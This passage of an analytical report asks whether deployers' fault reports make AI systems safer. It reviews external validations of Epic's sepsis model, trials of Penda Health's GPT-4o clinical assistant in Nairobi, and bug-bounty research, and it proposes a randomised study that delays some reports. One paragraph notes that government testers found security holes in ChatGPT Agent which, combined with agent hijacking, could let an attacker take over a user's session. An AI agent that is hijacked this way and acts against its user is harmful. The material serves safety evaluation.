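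The University of Michigan's hospital then compared the scores with its patients' outcomes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's own figures had been between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. At the threshold the researchers tested, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It caught only 183 cases in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

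The problem extended beyond Michigan. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's scores in outside validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's other models also did worse in real hospitals than in the company's own reports.

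Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before live use. Hospitals differ, so one threshold won't suit them all, but changing the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms. It can't raise the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, about 17 months after the Michigan study. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three reasons for the first version's poor results. That version used antibiotics as a predictor, so a score could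 rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Its developers had compared it with outcome labels that weren't clinical, and it didn't transfer well between hospitals. The changes in the second version closely match these criticisms.

Andrew Wong was the lead author on both the original test and this retest, and Michigan was again one of the sites. The new study covered 227,091 visits and admissions at four health systems. Each system used the second version for its alerts and ran the first silently on the same patients.

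| Measure, across the four systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site and every threshold. These were new patients, so the improvement counts as a fix that holds on new cases. Some of it may come from the definition of sepsis, because Epic had trained the second version on Sepsis-3 and the researchers also used Sepsis-3 to evaluate it. All four health systems had also trained it on their own records first. Wong and colleagues therefore can't tell how well it would perform without local training, or how much of the improvement came from Epic and how much from the hospitals' data.

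The repaired model still has obvious limits. At Michigan, a threshold that caught 60% of the 1,345 sepsis cases in the analysis (about 807) would have raised some 5,300 false alarms. The analysis left out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. If those cases count as misses, the model would have caught about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases.

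The timing of Epic's redesign and the close match between the hospitals' criticisms and the changes suggest that their findings influenced it. Several published failures would probably also matter to a company that sells to hospitals. But decision trees of this kind were already a standard technique, other groups had built competing sepsis models, and Epic might have updated a 2018 model by 2022 anyway. Outsiders can't determine how much the hospitals contributed without Epic's records of why it made each change. The hospitals also published their results in medical journals, which puts more pressure on a company than a support ticket does.

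There is no good evidence yet that the redesign reduced harm. Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to measure deaths. The redesign also can't help patients at hospitals that haven't installed it. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, nearly three years after its release, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Penda Health's assistant

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Penda, the deployer, designed the assistant and wrote its prompts.

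In the first version, introduced in February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of the answers and found none unsafe, though one lacked enough documentation to judge. But a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8% (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*).

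Chance can't easily explain the difference. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, a sample of 99 would contain no harmful answers about once in 3,000 times. The panel probably applied a stricter standard, since it rated 78 of the 115 cases as minor concerns. If only the 37 major concerns count, the rate is 2.5%, and a sample of 99 would contain none about 8% of the time. Officers fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 67 cases, though follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm. A deployer that evaluates its own assistant can evidently miss problems even when clinicians do the judging.

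The second version, from January 2025, checks the notes automatically. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell is a suggestion, and a red alert interrupts the officer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers its rollout at 15 clinics over nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly chose half the officers in each clinic to use it. For the others, the assistant ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians then rated 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the assistant.

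In the main part of the study, officers with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. These rates are high partly because the raters were strict. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When OpenAI's models rated the visits using the same instructions, the reduction in treatment errors was 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model rates notes more favourably when another language model has helped to improve them.

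### What the clinics changed

These reductions measure the benefit of having the assistant, not of giving feedback about it. The feedback came from Penda's staff, who tested the assistant, watched officers use it and collected complaints. They found, for instance, that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the officer had finished writing. The assistant also asked for children's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely measure, and slowed down when many clinics used it at once. Penda corrected the triggers and prompts and rewrote the software so that answers arrived in under three seconds on average.

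Penda made the last of these repairs during the first month of live use. From March, it also coached officers, appointed colleagues to promote the assistant, and showed each officer how often they left a red alert unresolved. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the assistant, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The reductions in errors changed as follows.

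| Errors in | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing investigations | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Korom and colleagues credit the coaching with much of the improvement and call the later effect significantly greater. But by a rough calculation from their published intervals, the change for history-taking is only just statistically significant at the 5% level, and the changes for diagnosis and treatment are not significant. Penda also repaired the software within weeks of starting the coaching, so nobody can say which helped more. The fall in unresolved alerts is clearer, although officers knew that Penda was measuring it.

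All these changes were to the software, the prompts and the way officers worked. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says the assistant used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and mentions no change to the model in response to the clinics' findings. Yet OpenAI worked unusually closely with Penda. It paid for the study, helped to analyse it and advised Penda on developing the assistant. OpenAI argued that the model's ability was no longer the limiting factor. That may have been right for Penda, where better prompts and faster software evidently helped. But officers also gave 1,069 answers a thumbs-down, and even a few of those could have made a useful test set for the developer once a clinician had checked them.

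The Penda study is therefore good evidence that a deployer can find and fix faults in its own part of a system. On whether feedback to developers makes models safer, it shows only that flaws were found.

### Fewer errors, but no clear effect on patients

A later trial measured whether the assistant improved patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics in 2025 and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or having a diagnosis missed, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't.

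The raw failure rate was slightly lower without the assistant, but some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial can't establish whether the assistant reduced failures. But independent physicians judged the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes to be better in the assistant group.

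Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. A fall to 1.5% would also be worthwhile, but a trial would need over 30,000 patients to detect it, on similar assumptions. They also cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. Repairing one fault would normally have a smaller effect than the whole assistant, so a single hospital has almost no chance of showing that its report reduced harm.

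Easier measures of harm can mislead. In the earlier Penda study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Patients may have been more satisfied when they got the antibiotic they wanted. If a clinic had counted patients who didn't go elsewhere as successes, it would have rewarded inappropriate prescribing.

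The trial also shows how easily a change in the model can confuse such comparisons. The paper identifies the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial began on 22 April, so either the model changed during the trial or the description is wrong. The paper doesn't link the release to anything Penda had reported.

### Comparison: government testers and OpenAI

OpenAI's work in 2025 with government testers, who aren't deployers, gives some idea of how quickly a developer can act on feedback. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published that September, OpenAI reported that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of a user's session about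 half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen reports. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies and further training of its classifiers. It didn't publish how long it took to fix the problems in each report.

These cases show that feedback got flaws fixed. The British institute's repeated testing may have achieved more, but OpenAI didn't publish results on held-out attacks. The fixes were probably quick largely because of the kind of fault. An engineer can close a hole in ordinary software in a day, whereas a model that favours the opening of a message may need retraining. The testers could also contact OpenAI's staff directly and had deeper access than customers get. A hospital could secure direct contact through its contract,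 but that wouldn't make the faults it reports any easier to fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want repair times to be published. These would be more useful alongside figures on how often new variants of an attack succeed after the fix, since a narrow filter can be quick to add but may miss those variants.

### Comparison: bug bounties for software

Companies have paid outsiders to find security holes in software for much longer than they have paid them to find flaws in AI models. The research that Piao and colleagues review shows that these bounties increase the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work, but it doesn't show that fewer vulnerabilities remain.

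Research on whether finding security holes makes software safer is mixed. Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), couldn't rule out that people kept finding holes in a program at a constant rate for years. If so, each repair made little difference to the number left. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), found a more hopeful pattern in the OpenBSD operating system. Over seven and a half years, people reported fewer and fewer holes in the code that was there at the start of that period. The decline was slow, and half of the holes took at least 2.6 years to be reported. Neither study isolates the effect of a bounty, and OpenBSD may be a favourable case because its developers put unusual effort into security.

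The number of flaw reports is a poor measure of safety for AI models, as it is for software, because it can fall either when flaws become rarer or when testers lose interest.

The gradual decline in reported OpenBSD vulnerabilities is harder to reproduce in AI models. Ozment and Schechter could follow the same lines of code from one release to the next, and a line that a programmer corrected normally stayed correct. When a model omits chest pain, the fault is a higher probability of a bad answer across many possible messages, rather than a single faulty line. A repair may reduce that probability without removing it. Training a new model from scratch also replaces the repaired weights. Only the training examples and tests used in the repair carry over, so a developer that loses them may have to wait for another hospital to report the same fault.

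Fixes are easier to distribute for models behind an API than for ordinary software, where users have to install a patch and many don't. A developer that repairs such a model can deliver the new version the same day to every customer who uses the alias, though customers who have pinned an old snapshot still have to switch to it.

### What would have happened without the report?

Even if a fault stays fixed, the report may not be the reason. Developers train new models for many reasons, and a new model may leave out fewer symptoms because it is better overall. OpenAI says that its models' score on HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3. A hospital that reported a medical fault in GPT-4o and retested it on o3 might well have seen an improvement even if nobody at OpenAI had read the report.

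A better comparison includes a similar fault that nobody reported to the developer. For example, the hospital's test set might also show that the model leaves out patients' allergies.

| Fault | Old model | New model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost symptoms, reported | 2.4% | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Lost allergies, not reported | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2 points |

If the two faults would otherwise have improved equally, the report accounts for only 0.4 of the 1.6 points. But a single pair of faults isn't enough to show that they would have. The developer may already have been working on symptoms. The repair for symptoms may also have helped with allergies, and the comparison would then understate the report's effect.

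### A study that delays some reports

A randomised study could answer the question much better, but it would need a developer willing to take part and an independent body to receive the reports.

1. The body collects about 200 faults that deployers have confirmed. It groups related faults, so that a hospital's lost symptoms and an insurer's lost cancellation dates count as one fault if they seem to have the same cause.
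2. For each fault, people who don't work for the developer write 40 held-out variants.
3. The body randomly sends half of the faults to the developer at once and keeps the other half until the developer has released its next version.
4. Graders who don't know which faults the developer received run all the variants on the new version.

Ordinary progress would affect both reported and unreported faults, so the difference between their failure rates would measure what the reports added. The comparison should include every fault the developer received, even those it ignored. Without the ignored faults, it would measure how well repairs work, but a hospital deciding whether to report a fault needs to know how much reporting achieves on average.

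Two hundred faults should be enough to detect a fairly large effect. Suppose that the average failure rate in the delayed group is 40%, that rates for individual faults vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. The number of faults needed in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² = 98.

The main threat to the result is that training on the reported faults may also improve those whose reports were delayed. The two groups would then look more alike, and the study would underestimate the value of reporting. Grouping faults by cause reduces this problem but can't remove it, because nobody fully knows which faults share a cause until someone has repaired them. Taking part might also make the developer more diligent than usual, so the result would show what reports can achieve with a willing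 developer.

### Is it ethical to wait?

The study would withhold information about known faults from the only company that can repair them. At Penda, one group of officers couldn't see the assistant's alerts, and a young adult they treated for chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the assistant had raised several red alerts. Reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the death if the officer had seen and followed them. Penda could reasonably defend hiding the alerts because nobody knew beforehand whether the assistant would do more good than harm. Withholding news of a confirmed fault is harder to defend, because few people doubt that a developer should hear about it.

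The study should therefore exclude any fault that could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone, and any that the law requires a company to correct. The hospital would therefore report the lost mention of chest pain to the developer immediately. Affected deployers should hear about every other fault at once, with advice on how to work around it, and an independent board should be able to end a delay. Under these rules, the study could measure whether fixes hold on new cases but probably not whether they reduce harm, and its results might not apply to the most serious faults.

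Delaying some reports for a study is easier to justify if they would have had to wait anyway. A developer with 300 reports and enough staff to handle 40 could take the urgent ones first and choose among the rest by lottery. The lottery wouldn't lengthen the queue, and it would give researchers the two groups they need to compare, those chosen and those left waiting.

Instead of random delays, researchers could use the date when a developer stops adding data before it trains a new version. Reports that arrive in the week before that date can influence the version, while those from the following week can only influence the next one. If reporters don't know the date, faults from the two weeks should be similar on average, and researchers could compare them on held-out variants. Each comparison would include few faults, so the developer would have to repeat it over several versions. It would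 also have to record which reports it used for each version and let someone outside the company check the record.
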